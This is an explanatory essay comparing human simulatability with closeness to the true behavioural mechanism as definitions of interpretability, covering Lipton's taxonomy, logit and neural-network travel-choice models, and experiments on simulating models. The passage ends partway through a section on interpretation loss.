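# Two definitions of interpretability for neural networks: human simulatability and closeness to the true behavioural mechanism

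## Lipton's analysis of interpretability and the choice models it was applied to

Researchers want statistical and machine-learning models to be interpretable as well as accurate, meaning that people should be able to understand a model or learn something from it beyond its predictions. They have never agreed on exactly what this requires. The disagreement matters for models of travel choices, because planners use these models to set fares and choose bus routes.

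A planner who has surveyed commuters and wants to predict who will take the bus to work can fit a logit model or train a neural network. A logit model, the standard statistical model of choices among a few alternatives, scores each alternative, usually with a short weighted sum of things like cost and travel time. A neural network turns the same survey answers into scores through several layers of arithmetic with thousands of adjustable numbers. Wang, Mo and Zhao (2020), in *Theory-based residual neural networks*, rated networks low on interpretability and logit-type models high. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) had reached the opposite conclusion in the August 2019 version of *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, calling the network "both more predictive and interpretable" than a two-option logit, unless the modeller already has complete knowledge of the choice task and the sample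 is small (under 10,000). Shenhao Wang and Jinhua Zhao co-wrote both papers.

Some of this conflict is only apparent, since the 2020 rating largely reflects what researchers commonly believe about small and large models. But "interpretable" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a person can work through the model in their head, or that the model comes close to the real mechanism behind people's choices. The 2020 paper describes both meanings and adopts the second. It cites Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of California, San Diego, on the ambiguity.

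### Why Lipton found the term ill-defined

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, started from the frequent claim that linear models, which predict from a weighted sum of their inputs, are preferable to deep neural networks because they are interpretable. Few of the people who made such claims defined the word. Lipton considered two explanations, that everyone agrees on the definition but nobody has written it down, or that the term is ill-defined and claims about it have a "quasi-scientific character". After reviewing the literature, he settled on the second. He found that researchers wanted interpretability for different and sometimes conflicting purposes, and disagreed about which features of a model provide it.

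Lipton did find a common thread in demands for interpretability. He argues that they arise when a model's performance on a test set fails to capture the real consequences of using it. Researchers usually grade a model using only its predictions and the right answers for the test set, which is data they held back from training. Someone who has seen the grade and still asks for an interpretation must want something that the grade leaves out. For example, an employer wants a hiring algorithm to raise productivity and also to be ethical and legal, but nobody has a good formula for ethics or legality. The world may also change once the model is in use, so that the test set no longer resembles it.

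Lipton grouped these unmet wants under five desiderata: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making. He was doubtful about trust. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, accuracy is enough and interpretation adds nothing. But it may instead mean something like feeling comfortable handing over control, in which case it matters which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many. Handing control to a model that errs only where humans also err does no additional harm, while a model that fails on cases humans find easy may always need a supervisor.

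Causality and transferability bear most directly on transport planning. Researchers hope to learn about causes from models fitted to associations, but a hidden common cause can produce an association by itself, so interpreting a model at best supplies hypotheses to test. Lipton illustrates transferability with a model of deaths from pneumonia that gave asthmatic patients a lower risk. Asthmatics in the data did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that produced the pattern. A planner who changes a fare likewise alters the conditions under which the data arose.

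Informativeness means giving a human decision-maker something useful beyond the output. For example, a diagnostic program might point a doctor to similar past cases. The last desideratum came from worries about decisions such as bail and parole, where courts use predictions of reoffending. High accuracy gives little assurance that these predictions do not discriminate by race. Lipton added that, under new European Union regulations, people should be able to contest an algorithmic decision, and that this requires the decision to come with reasons that could be shown to be false.

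### Transparency and post-hoc interpretation

Lipton first asked what people want from interpretability, then divided the properties of models that might provide it into two groups. The first, transparency, concerns how the model works. The second, post-hoc interpretation, is information that someone draws from a trained model without following how it computes.

Lipton describes transparency at three levels. At the level of the whole model, he calls it simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. "Reasonable" is subjective, but he thought human mental capacity was so limited that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. He also noted that a large model may need little work to make a single prediction. For example, a decision tree may have thousands of branches,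 while any single case passes through only a dozen. Because simulatability depends on size and effort, no type of model has it automatically. A linear model with enough inputs, or a long enough list of rules, is harder to follow than a compact neural network.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. For example, a branch of a decision tree might be labelled "diastolic blood pressure over 150". This requirement rules out models whose inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered. Lipton warned against trusting the apparent meanings too much. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity.

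Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a single solution, even on unseen data. When Lipton wrote, there was no such guarantee for deep networks. He remarked that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

The four kinds of post-hoc interpretation are looser:

- Text explanations, as when researchers train a second model to put a first model's strategy into words. In the case Lipton cites, the training material was explanations by human players, so the sentences may sound right and still misdescribe what the first model does.
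- Visualisations of what a network has learned. One group altered images so as to excite chosen units of an image classifier, and dog faces appeared all over them, probably because the training pictures contained so many animals.
- Local explanations, which describe how the output depends on the inputs near one particular case. The usual tool is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. A gradient may hold only at that point, and moving a single pixel can give a very different picture.
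- Explanation by example, which lists the past cases that the model treats as most similar, much as a doctor cites case studies.

These methods don't reduce predictive performance, because they leave the model unchanged. The danger is that people may tune explanations until they are pleasing. Lipton compared this with college admissions, where officials' appeals to "leadership" or "originality" have disguised discrimination.

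### Linear models against deep networks

Lipton used this taxonomy to conclude that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models have the advantage in algorithmic transparency, but they lose simulatability when they have very many inputs and decomposability when the inputs are heavily engineered. Such engineering is common because a linear model often needs hand-made inputs to predict as well as a network that takes raw data. Lipton and two co-authors had seen this with clinical records, where linear models approached a network's performance only once their inputs had become hard to read. Networks have the advantage for some post-hoc purposes. Lipton granted that linear models have the better record in the study of the natural world, but he knew of no theoretical reason why they must.

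Lipton advised that every claim about interpretability should specify a definition. A researcher who claims transparency can demonstrate it directly, while one who offers a post-hoc interpretation should state its objective and show evidence that the interpretation meets it.

Lipton's argument is mostly conceptual. It shows that either a linear model or a neural network can be the more interpretable of the two, but not which one is in a given field. The utility function of a choice model often has fewer than ten parameters, as Wang and colleagues note in their 2020 paper, while a neural network's can have millions. A person can simulate a choice model of that size but not a network that large. Lipton's counterexamples depend on a large linear model or a small network, and travel-demand researchers usually have neither.

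Lipton (2018) revised *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* for the magazine *ACM Queue*, and *Communications of the ACM* reprinted it that October. He kept the taxonomy and conclusions but criticised post-hoc methods more strongly, complaining that researchers who produce text explanations and visualisations have no rigorous standard of correctness and sometimes just ask people which explanation they prefer. He also questioned a popular method that fits a small linear model around a single prediction, since it is unclear what this adds to the gradient when one is available. He removed the passage on contesting decisions. He also changed a claim about tricks for raising a credit score, writing in 2016 that they do not fundamentally change a person's ability to repay and in 2018 that they may.

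Researchers still use Lipton's categories and still dispute the definition of interpretability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls interpretability ill-defined and sorts its candidate models by his three levels of transparency. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) say that Lipton, among others, never supplied a formal way to verify that a model is interpretable. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) proposes that people choose the premises and that whether a model satisfies them is then a formal matter that needs no user study. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) still makes the assumption Lipton attacked, holding that classical models generally differ from machine-learning ones in being highly interpretable.

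### Utility, the random term and the logit formula

The classical model in the planner's example comes from economics. Daniel McFadden described it in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), and soon used it to forecast ridership on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway then under construction around San Francisco. He recalled in Access Magazine that the official forecast was about 15 per cent of work trips, his team's was 6.3 per cent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2. He added that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because they had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep using the bus.

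The model assumes that each person gives every alternative a score, which economists call utility, and picks the highest. The utility of alternative k is

U_k = V_k + ε_k

where V_k is the part that the modeller can compute from recorded circumstances, such as cost and time, and ε_k is a random term for everything else. Small (2005), in *Fundamentals of Economic Demand Modeling*, attributes the random term to randomness in individuals' behaviour or, more likely, to differences between people who look identical in the data. So a choice that is perfectly definite for the person who makes it can still be a matter of probability for the modeller.

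To get probabilities, one has to assume a distribution for the random terms. If they are independent of each other and all follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the probability of choosing k is

P_k = exp(V_k) / [exp(V_1) + exp(V_2) + … + exp(V_K)]

This is the logit model, whose formula machine-learning researchers know as the softmax. Only differences between utilities matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. An option's probability follows an S-shaped curve as its utility rises. In an example from TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, raising the utility of driving from −1.5 to 0 lifts its probability from 21 to 55 per cent, while a rise of the same size from 1.5 to 3 lifts it only from 84 to 96 per cent.

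Small reports a real model of this kind, which McFadden's group estimated from 771 Bay Area commuters before the railway opened:

V = −0.0412 × (cost ÷ wage) − 0.0201 × (time in the vehicle) − 0.0531 × (time walking and waiting) + constant

Cost is in dollars for the round trip, the wage is after tax in dollars per minute, and times are in minutes. The constant is 0 for a bus that people walk to and −0.89 for driving alone. (The survey had two further alternatives, but in a logit model the odds between bus and car do not depend on them.) Now imagine a commuter who earns 12 dollars an hour, or 0.20 a minute, and faces these conditions:

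| | Bus | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip cost (dollars) | 2 | 4 |
| Cost ÷ wage (minutes) | 10 | 20 |
| Time in the vehicle (minutes) | 60 | 40 |
| Time walking and waiting (minutes) | 30 | 5 |
| Utility V | −3.21 | −2.78 |

The car's utility is 0.43 higher than the bus's, so the probability of taking the bus is 1 / (1 + exp(0.43)), or about 39 per cent. If the round-trip fare rises to 3 dollars, the bus's utility falls by a further 0.21 and the probability drops to about 35 per cent. Anyone with a calculator can check every step, which is what Lipton means by simulatability.

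Besides one commuter's probability, the planner will usually want elasticities and the value of travel time. The choice probability function s(x) gives the probability of taking the bus when the recorded circumstances are x. The elasticity is the percentage change in that probability when a price or travel time changes by one per cent, or (ds/dx) × (x/s). For this commuter, the elasticity with respect to the bus fare is about −0.25. The value of travel time is the amount of money a traveller would give up to save some time, and it equals the slope of s(x) with respect to time divided by its slope with respect to cost. In a logit model both slopes contain the factor s(1 − s), which cancels and leaves a ratio of coefficients. Here time in the vehicle is worth 49 per cent of the wage, or 5.85 dollars an hour, and time spent walking and waiting is worth 129 per cent, or about 15.50 dollars an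 hour.

### Feedforward networks and the reading of their last layer as utilities

A feedforward network computes V_k differently. It passes the inputs through a series of layers, and each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, adds constants, and replaces any negative result with zero:

g(x) = max(0, Wx + b)

W holds the weights and b the constants. The last layer produces one number for each alternative, and the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the probabilities fit the choices in the data. Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018), in another paper titled *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, draw a network for travel choices with 25 inputs, seven hidden layers of 100 units and five alternatives. A fully connected network of that shape has 63,705 weights and constants, while the Bay Area logit has six coefficients.

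Removing the hidden layers leaves a logit model, so the logit is a special case of the network. *DeepLogit* (2025) uses this relation to build an ordinary logit as a very small network whose one hidden layer holds the utilities.

The shared softmax is also why the numbers that enter it can be read as utilities. Wang and colleagues (2020) show that if people maximise utility and the random terms are independent Gumbel variables, the choice probabilities take the softmax form. They also give McFadden's converse: if the probabilities take that form and the random terms are independent and identically distributed, then, under a technical condition, those terms must be Gumbel. A network that ends in a softmax therefore fits the same theory of choice as the logit, but its hidden layers specify utility, which a modeller would otherwise do by hand.

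This reading is legitimate but establishes little, because any set of positive probabilities is the softmax of its own logarithms. One can therefore always find "utilities" behind a model's output, whether or not anybody was maximising anything. The network's utilities are also less constrained than those in the example above, where the utility of the bus depends on the bus's own cost and times. In a fully connected network, it can also change when parking becomes more expensive.

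The reading does provide a way to get the planner's quantities out of a network. Wang, Wang and Zhao list formulas for market shares, elasticities, values of time and changes in social welfare, all computed from the network's utilities, its choice probability function or the slopes of that function. None of this requires inspecting the weights, which would not help much anyway because, as Wang, Wang and colleagues point out, different sets of weights can produce exactly the same s(x). In Lipton's terms, computing these quantities is post-hoc interpretation, and an elasticity is a local explanation because it is a gradient at one point. Wang, Wang and colleagues say that their measure covers post-hoc interpretability restricted to economic information and leaves simulatability and decomposability aside.

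The logit keeps the advantage in algorithmic transparency that Lipton described. When utilities are linear in the coefficients, its likelihood has a single peak, so everyone who fits the model to the same data gets the same estimates. Two training runs of the same neural network on the same data can produce quite different models that predict about equally well, and the researcher has to decide which to interpret.

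Neither a logit model nor a neural network meets the causal desideratum just by fitting the data. Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling*, grant that logit coefficients have clear behavioural meaning under the model's assumptions, and that analysts usually explain neural networks only after training them. But both kinds of model describe associations in the observed data. In their example, if higher incomes lead people to buy cars, a simulation that raises income and holds car ownership fixed leaves out part of the change in how people travel. A modeller can make this mistake as easily with a small logit model as with a large neural network.

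## The case for human simulatability

To simulate a model in Lipton's sense, a person has to work through its calculations and arrive at the output, so knowing which inputs matter most is not enough. The person's question determines whether the whole model must be small or only the work behind one prediction. With a large decision tree, a commuter who wants to dispute a prediction needs only a minute to check the few questions that led to it, while a planner who wants to know how the model treats the whole city has to read the entire tree. In a logit model, the work behind each prediction grows with the size of the model because every prediction uses every coefficient.

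### A two-variable logit and a five-layer network

Suppose a modeller describes the choice between bus and car with just two variables, the money c that the bus saves (in dollars) and the time t that it adds (in minutes):

V_bus − V_car = 0.2 + 0.3c − 0.04t

The coefficients are hypothetical. For a commuter who would save 2 dollars and lose 30 minutes, the difference in utility is 0.2 + 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the probability of taking the bus is 1 / (1 + exp(0.4)), or about 40 per cent. This takes two multiplications, two additions and a few keystrokes for the last formula. A person can also work backwards to find that, with a saving of 2 dollars, the two utilities are equal when the bus adds 20 minutes. The model therefore predicts that most such commuters will drive if the bus adds more than that.

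Wang and colleagues, in the paper that rated networks above a two-option logit, used a network with five layers of 100 units and either 20 or 50 inputs. With 20 inputs, each unit in the first layer needs 20 multiplications and each unit in the next four layers needs 100. The output needs another 100:

20 × 100 + 4 × (100 × 100) + 100 = 42,100

There are about as many additions as multiplications, and 500 checks for negative numbers. At ten seconds each, the multiplications alone would take 117 hours, or about three working weeks, to produce the result for one commuter. A person could skip some of them, because a unit whose output is zero adds nothing to the next layer, but more than 22,000 would remain even if half the units in every layer output zero.

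### What a person can do with a model they can run

People who can simulate a model can check it. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a defence lawyer who may want to verify that a client's risk score follows from the client's details, and to argue about how much the score would change if one detail were slightly different. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar case for hospitals, where clinicians could compare each of the model's steps with their own expertise and consider outside influences such as systematic bias in the data.

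A person can also spot an absurd rule in a simulatable model. A positive coefficient on the bus fare would mean that higher fares attract passengers, which anyone could reject without a test set. In Lipton's pneumonia example, a doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk could object before the hospital used the model.

A reader can foresee some errors in the same way. The formula above has no term for car ownership, so it gives a commuter without a car the same 40 per cent chance of taking the bus. It also treats the fiftieth extra minute like the first. Anyone who reads the formula can see that both faults apply to every commuter, but someone who plots a network's response to the fare sees only the response for the commuters they chose to plot.

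None of this requires the true choice probabilities, which is the main advantage of simulatability over closeness to the behavioural mechanism. Measuring closeness requires comparing the model's s(x) with the true s*(x), which nobody knows for real survey data. Wang and colleagues could calculate the difference only in simulations where they had set s*(x) themselves. Rejecting a positive fare coefficient requires only the rough knowledge that commuters dislike paying more.

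### Whether people manage it in practice

Slack and colleagues tested how well people run models by hand. They recruited 1,000 participants online and gave each one a decision tree, a logistic regression and a tiny neural network with three units per hidden layer. The data were artificial, with two to five unnamed inputs, so participants couldn't use knowledge of the subject. For the logistic regression, participants followed a worksheet to multiply the numbers on each line, add the results and put the total into the probability formula. The answer was always yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time. Participants then had to work out the model's new answer after a small change to the inputs. They could see their earlier calculations but had no worksheet for new ones.

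The researchers analysed the 930 people who passed an addition check and said they had really tried:

| | Ran the model correctly | Right after the small change | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logit | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The order matches what most researchers would expect. But the logit's lead over the network in the first column is small enough to be due to chance, perhaps because the two worksheets were so similar. The difference was clearer after the small change, when people with the network did no better than guessing.

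The low scores are more troubling for the case for simulatability. More than a third of participants got the wrong answer when simulating a logistic regression with at most five inputs, despite step-by-step instructions. Slack and colleagues suspect that some of them had not understood the task, and a trained planner would presumably do better. Still, the people a model affects may be unable to simulate it, even if it is simulatable in principle.

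Slack and colleagues also counted the operations needed to run each model. People took longer as the count rose, sometimes more than half an hour for a network, and they seemed to struggle above about 100 operations. Only networks needed that many, so the study could not separate the effect of operation count from that of model type. The network with 42,100 multiplications is hundreds of times over that 100-operation level.

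Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked whether being able to simulate a model helps people. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-input and eight-input versions nearly always predicted the same rounded price, so that only the presentation differed. Participants first guessed what the model would predict. Their simulation error was |m − u|, where m is the model's prediction and u is the guess.

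In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, seeing the formula helped people guess only when it had few inputs. Those who saw the two-input formula guessed best, and those who saw the eight-input formula guessed worst, behind those who saw no formula.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not, even though they ought to have caught such an absurd rule. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States.

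The last two experiments point to information overload as the cause. Participants who could see the formula corrected the model better when they had estimated every price before seeing the model. When a note drew attention to the apartment's odd layout, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. A simulatable model therefore lets people find a bad rule but does not make them look for it. However, the participants were members of the public paid a flat fee to price a dozen apartments, and a planner who spends weeks on one model has more reason to look.

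Simulating a model also differs from judging how good it is. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports an experiment in which people used explanations to try to pick the more accurate of two models. The number of features in the explanation had no detectable effect on their success.

### Predicting outputs with the help of an explanation

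Nobody can run a large network by hand, so researchers have loosened the test for simulatability. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) counts a model as simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs by any means, which drops Lipton's requirement that the person follow the calculations. Experiments using this definition usually measure the value of a post-hoc interpretation.

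Researchers commonly test simulatability with two tasks. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the model's output for an altered version of that input.

People can easily pass both tasks without understanding the model. If it is usually right, they will match it by solving the problem themselves. An explanation can also reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal guarded against both problems by balancing the cases that the model got right and wrong, and by explaining different cases from the ones they tested. Their participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, predicted its output for new cases, studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted again. The gain in accuracy between the two rounds measures what the explanations contributed.

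They ran 39 such tests with 32 undergraduates, on one network that classified film reviews as positive or negative and another that predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. Without explanations, participants matched the model on 63 per cent of the reviews and 71 per cent of the income records. Of the five explanation methods, only two produced a clear gain anywhere:

- LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single prediction, added 11 percentage points on the income records. On the reviews it added one point, which could easily be chance.
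- A method that compares each case with a typical past case added 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation, and nothing in forward simulation.

Hase and Bansal made twenty comparisons of this kind, and chance alone would produce about one result that strong. The margins of error were also around ten points, so the experiment could have missed modest benefits. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped, which supports Lipton's worry that people may prefer explanations because they are pleasing. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports another group's similar finding that highlighting parts of a picture did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about the picture.

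Human experiments are slow and expensive, and researchers soon looked for substitutes. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes algorithms that take the participants' place, which its authors checked against human results, including Hase and Bansal's. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, gave the job to GPT-4, a large language model. Their benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions on twelve topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. The questions have no objectively correct answer, so a predictor cannot succeed just by being right. GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with another model's answers and explanations, then estimated the probability ỹ(x) that this model would answer yes to a new question x. One of the benchmark's three measures is the average gap from the true probability y(x):

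(1/N) Σ |y(x) − ỹ(x)|

Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation on two small language models. Averaged over all topics, none did better than showing GPT-4 the same examples without explanations. Results on individual topics were mixed. On another measure, where lower is better, one method improved the score for harmful requests from 0.11 to 0.08, while a different method worsened the score for hiring decisions from 0.10 to 0.13. GPT-4's predictions improved when the researchers supplied explanations they knew to be true, so it could use good explanations.

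*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the automated tests themselves. It had four newer language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that assigns biographies to professions. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so a language model that always named the correct class would score 50 per cent. Yet on several datasets, language models that were told nothing about the classifier except the names of its classes scored above 70 per cent, so they must have shared at least 40 per cent of its mistakes. Explanations raised the scores slightly for three of the four language models and not at all for the other.

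Researchers can replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1" so that the language model has to learn from the explanations. Poché and colleagues found that the best "explanation" then merely revealed which class each label stood for. They recommend testing more of the classifier's errors and always including a baseline that reveals what the labels stand for.

Researchers still use both kinds of test. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes experiments with human users and language models, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare two kinds of explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the simulator is a network with the same architecture as the model it imitates, and the score is how much explanations improve its accuracy.

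Mills and colleagues point out that an "explanation" consisting of a copy of the model's weights would allow perfect simulation but provide almost no understanding. Only a computer could use such a copy, so high automated scores are weak evidence of simulatability in Lipton's sense, which requires a person to work through the model by hand. Results from human studies are better evidence, and they give little reason to expect that adding an explanation afterwards will make a large network simulatable.

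### Tree regularisation

Wu and colleagues try to train a network that is easier to follow. They start from Lipton's definition and observe that a network can often reach about the same accuracy with many different settings of its weights, some of which may be much easier to imitate than others. Ordinary training does not favour the easier ones, so attempts to summarise a finished network as a small decision tree tend to lose much of its logic.

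Their method, tree regularisation, adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

Σ L(y_n, ŷ_n) + λΨ(θ)

The first part is the usual prediction error, summed over the training examples. Ψ(θ) depends on the network's weights θ and is large when a decision tree would need many steps to reproduce the network's predictions. The number λ sets how much accuracy the modeller will give up for a simpler tree. Tree size does not change smoothly with the weights, so standard training methods cannot use it directly. Much of the technical work went into developing a version of the penalty that these methods can use.

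The method produces a network and a small decision tree that approximates it, and a person can step through the tree. Wu and colleagues applied the method to speech recognition and to treatment data for patients with sepsis or HIV. They report that the networks combined accuracy and simplicity better than networks trained with standard penalties on large weights, and that decision trees trained alone were noticeably less accurate.

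When a single small tree is not enough, Wu and colleagues divide the inputs into regions that experts already recognise, such as surgical and non-surgical patients in intensive care, and penalise the network separately in each. A transport modeller could do the same for households with and without cars.

The method's weakness is that people simulate the tree while the network makes the predictions. If the network is more accurate than its tree, the two must disagree in some cases, and a commuter who checked the tree in those cases would be checking the wrong calculation. A modeller could avoid this by using the tree to make the predictions, but would lose any extra accuracy the network had. Otherwise, the modeller should at least report how often the two disagree.

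### The constant-model objection

Wang and colleagues object in their 2020 paper that simulatability can favour useless models. If the most interpretable model is the one that is easiest to calculate in one's head, then it is a constant such as y = 0, which requires no calculation. In the planner's case, this model predicts that nobody takes the bus, whatever the fare. They conclude that the definition can mislead because it encourages modellers to leave out the richness of real behaviour.

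One answer is that Lipton's definition sets a threshold. A person can compute both y = 0 and the two-variable logit in reasonable time, so both are simulatable, and the definition gives no reason to prefer y = 0. But Lipton also describes some models as less transparent than others, and people who use simulatability often want to rank models by it.

The better answer is that modellers trade simulatability against accuracy, as Wu and colleagues do with λ, rather than maximising it alone. The objection would apply equally to training accuracy, since a model that memorises every answer scores perfectly but is useless for new cases.

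Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, show what such a trade looks like. They asked 334 people to estimate the outputs of mathematical formulas and describe how the formulas behave, and recorded whether the answers were right and how confident people were. From the answers they derived a score:

79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n_o − 3.4n_nao − 4.5n_naoc

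Here ℓ is the number of symbols in the formula and n_o is the number of operations. The term n_nao is the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic, such as a sine, and n_naoc is the number of times one of these is applied directly to another. The utility difference in the bus example has nine symbols and four operations, so it scores 75.3. Taking the logarithm of the money saved would lower the score to 71.2.

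A constant scores 78.9, so Wang and colleagues are right about the ranking. Virgolin and colleagues had removed constant formulas from their survey as uninteresting. But they then used a computer to search for formulas with both a good score and a low prediction error, on a scale where always predicting the average has an error of 100. Such a search produces a range of formulas, and no other formula beats any of them on both measures. A constant can appear only at one end of the range, as the simplest and least accurate formula, and a person decides how far from that end to go.

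How well the reply works therefore depends on how the person decides and what they count as accuracy. In the Singapore travel survey that Wang and colleagues used, always predicting the most popular option is right 44.8 per cent of the time, and their logit model is right 50.6 per cent. A modeller who cared a great deal about simplicity might not think a gain of about six points justifies a more complex model. But the constant prediction is useless to the planner mainly because it implies that changing fares would never affect anyone's choice (an elasticity of zero), and the percentage of correct predictions hardly reflects this.

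A stricter version of the reply avoids the problem by having the modeller set a limit on how much work a person should have to do, then choose the model that fits best within it. A logit whose slopes are all zero predicts the same probability for everyone, so a constant is a special case of the logit and can never fit the data better than the fitted logit. As long as people can manage a two-variable logit, there is no reason to choose y = 0. I think this answers the objection as Wang and colleagues state it.

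Their broader worry still holds, because limiting how much work a person must do to run a model also excludes models that may be close to the true behavioural mechanism. If the effect of a fare depends on income, distance and the weather together, the best model a person can run may be far from how commuters really choose. Checking the model's arithmetic would not reveal this, since simulatability depends only on the model and not on how commuters behave.

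A single limit is also hard to apply to different kinds of model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* classes decision trees and formulas found by search as simulatable, but does not compare interpretability across kinds of model, on the grounds that there is no consistent and objective way to do so. It uses the number of active inputs for linear models and the number of branches for trees. Slack and colleagues' count of operations could serve as a common scale, but in their experiment trees were the only models for which people's accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. A modeller can say that a logit with six coefficients is simpler than one with twelve, but has no agreed way to say whether it is simpler than a tree with ten endpoints.

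## The case for closeness to the true behavioural mechanism

A planner can follow every step of a model and still get a wrong forecast from it. Wang and colleagues therefore judge interpretability by comparing the model with the people it describes. Their 2020 paper on theory-based residual networks, which combine a choice model with a neural network, defines interpretability as "the capacity to approximate the true probabilistic behavioral mechanism", because of "the importance of behavioral realism in demand modeling".

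### The definition's place in Lipton's scheme

Wang and colleagues support this definition by citing two of their own earlier papers on neural networks for choice analysis; Lipton doesn't offer it. They class it as a type of post-hoc interpretation, but the post-hoc methods that Lipton lists describe the model rather than the true behavioural mechanism. For example, a plot can show exactly how a network's predicted probability of taking the bus falls as the fare rises, even if commuters behave quite differently. Under the second definition, the network is interpretable only if commuters behave roughly as the plot shows.

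Causality is the closest of Lipton's desiderata to this definition, because it covers the hope of learning about the world from a fitted model. Lipton treats that hope as a reason to want interpretability, whereas Wang and colleagues build it into the definition. Closeness to the behavioural mechanism is also the kind of metric Lipton suggested for future research. He thought richer loss functions and performance metrics could close some of the gap between what researchers optimise and what people want.

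### The argument from behavioural realism

A planner wants to know what would happen if the bus fare rose or a new service opened. The answer depends on how commuters would respond, so a model that predicts their responses wrongly will mislead the planner, even if it is easy to follow.

In the logit model that Wang and colleagues fitted to a travel survey in Singapore, a one per cent rise in the cost of the bus lowers the probability of taking it by 0.577 per cent and raises the probabilities of walking, ridesharing, driving and using an autonomous vehicle by 0.149 per cent each. The logit formula makes these last four figures identical, whatever the respondents chose.

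Suppose 100 commuters look the same in a survey that did not ask about car ownership. Forty take the bus, 40 drive and 20 walk. If a higher fare makes six of them give up the bus, a logit model predicts that four will drive and two will walk, because it keeps the ratio of drivers to walkers at two to one. But if the people who give up the bus mostly have no car, nearly all six will walk, and a planner who relied on the model will have prepared for too many extra cars.

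This shows that planners need realistic models, but one could still call realism "accuracy" or "validity" rather than interpretability. The better argument for the definition is that choice modellers interpret a model by reading its coefficients as facts about people. Van Cranenburgh, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Choice modelling in the age of machine learning* that these coefficients are meaningful only if the model and the theory behind it are correct. In the Bay Area logit, an hour in the vehicle was worth 49 per cent of an hour's wage. If commuters do not trade time for money in the way the formula assumes, someone who understands every step of it will still misunderstand the commuters.

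Under the second definition, the most interpretable model is whichever comes closest to real behaviour, so the argument does not favour neural networks in particular. Choice modellers have developed versions of the logit that let tastes vary between people and make some alternatives closer substitutes than others.

### What counts as realistic

Wang and colleagues do not define behavioural realism, but they criticise models that are too simple, such as y = 0, and models in which a tiny change in price produces a large change in choices, as when a 10-cent cut in the transit fare sharply raises the probability of using transit. So a realistic model should be richer than a small logit and more regular than many neural networks.

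However, regularity is only a rule of thumb. Prospect theory, a psychological account of choices under risk, allows extremely steep responses to probabilities near zero, because people exaggerate very small chances. A smoother model would be less realistic there.

Van Cranenburgh and colleagues describe a similar ideal among choice modellers, though without using the phrase. They write that choice modellers treat the best of their competing models as the true representation of the data. Choice modellers also regard that model as causal, since they take the direction of influence from behavioural theory, and so consider it suitable for predicting the effects of policies outside the range of the data. Machine-learning researchers usually care less about the mechanism and judge a model by how well it predicts new cases. The second definition applies the choice modellers' ideal to neural networks.

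Wang and colleagues also say that an interpretable model should be "consistent with the accepted behavior knowledge". This requirement is useful because a modeller can check it without knowing the true choice probabilities. But it can conflict with closeness to the true mechanism. Suppose commuters take a very low bus fare as a sign of bad service, so ridership at first rises with the fare. The model closest to their behaviour would reproduce this rise, but a modeller relying on accepted knowledge would reject that model.

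### Interpretation loss

In their 2019 paper comparing networks with a two-option logit, Wang and colleagues turn closeness into a number, which they call interpretation loss:

L(s) = ∫ (s*(x) − s(x))² dP(x)

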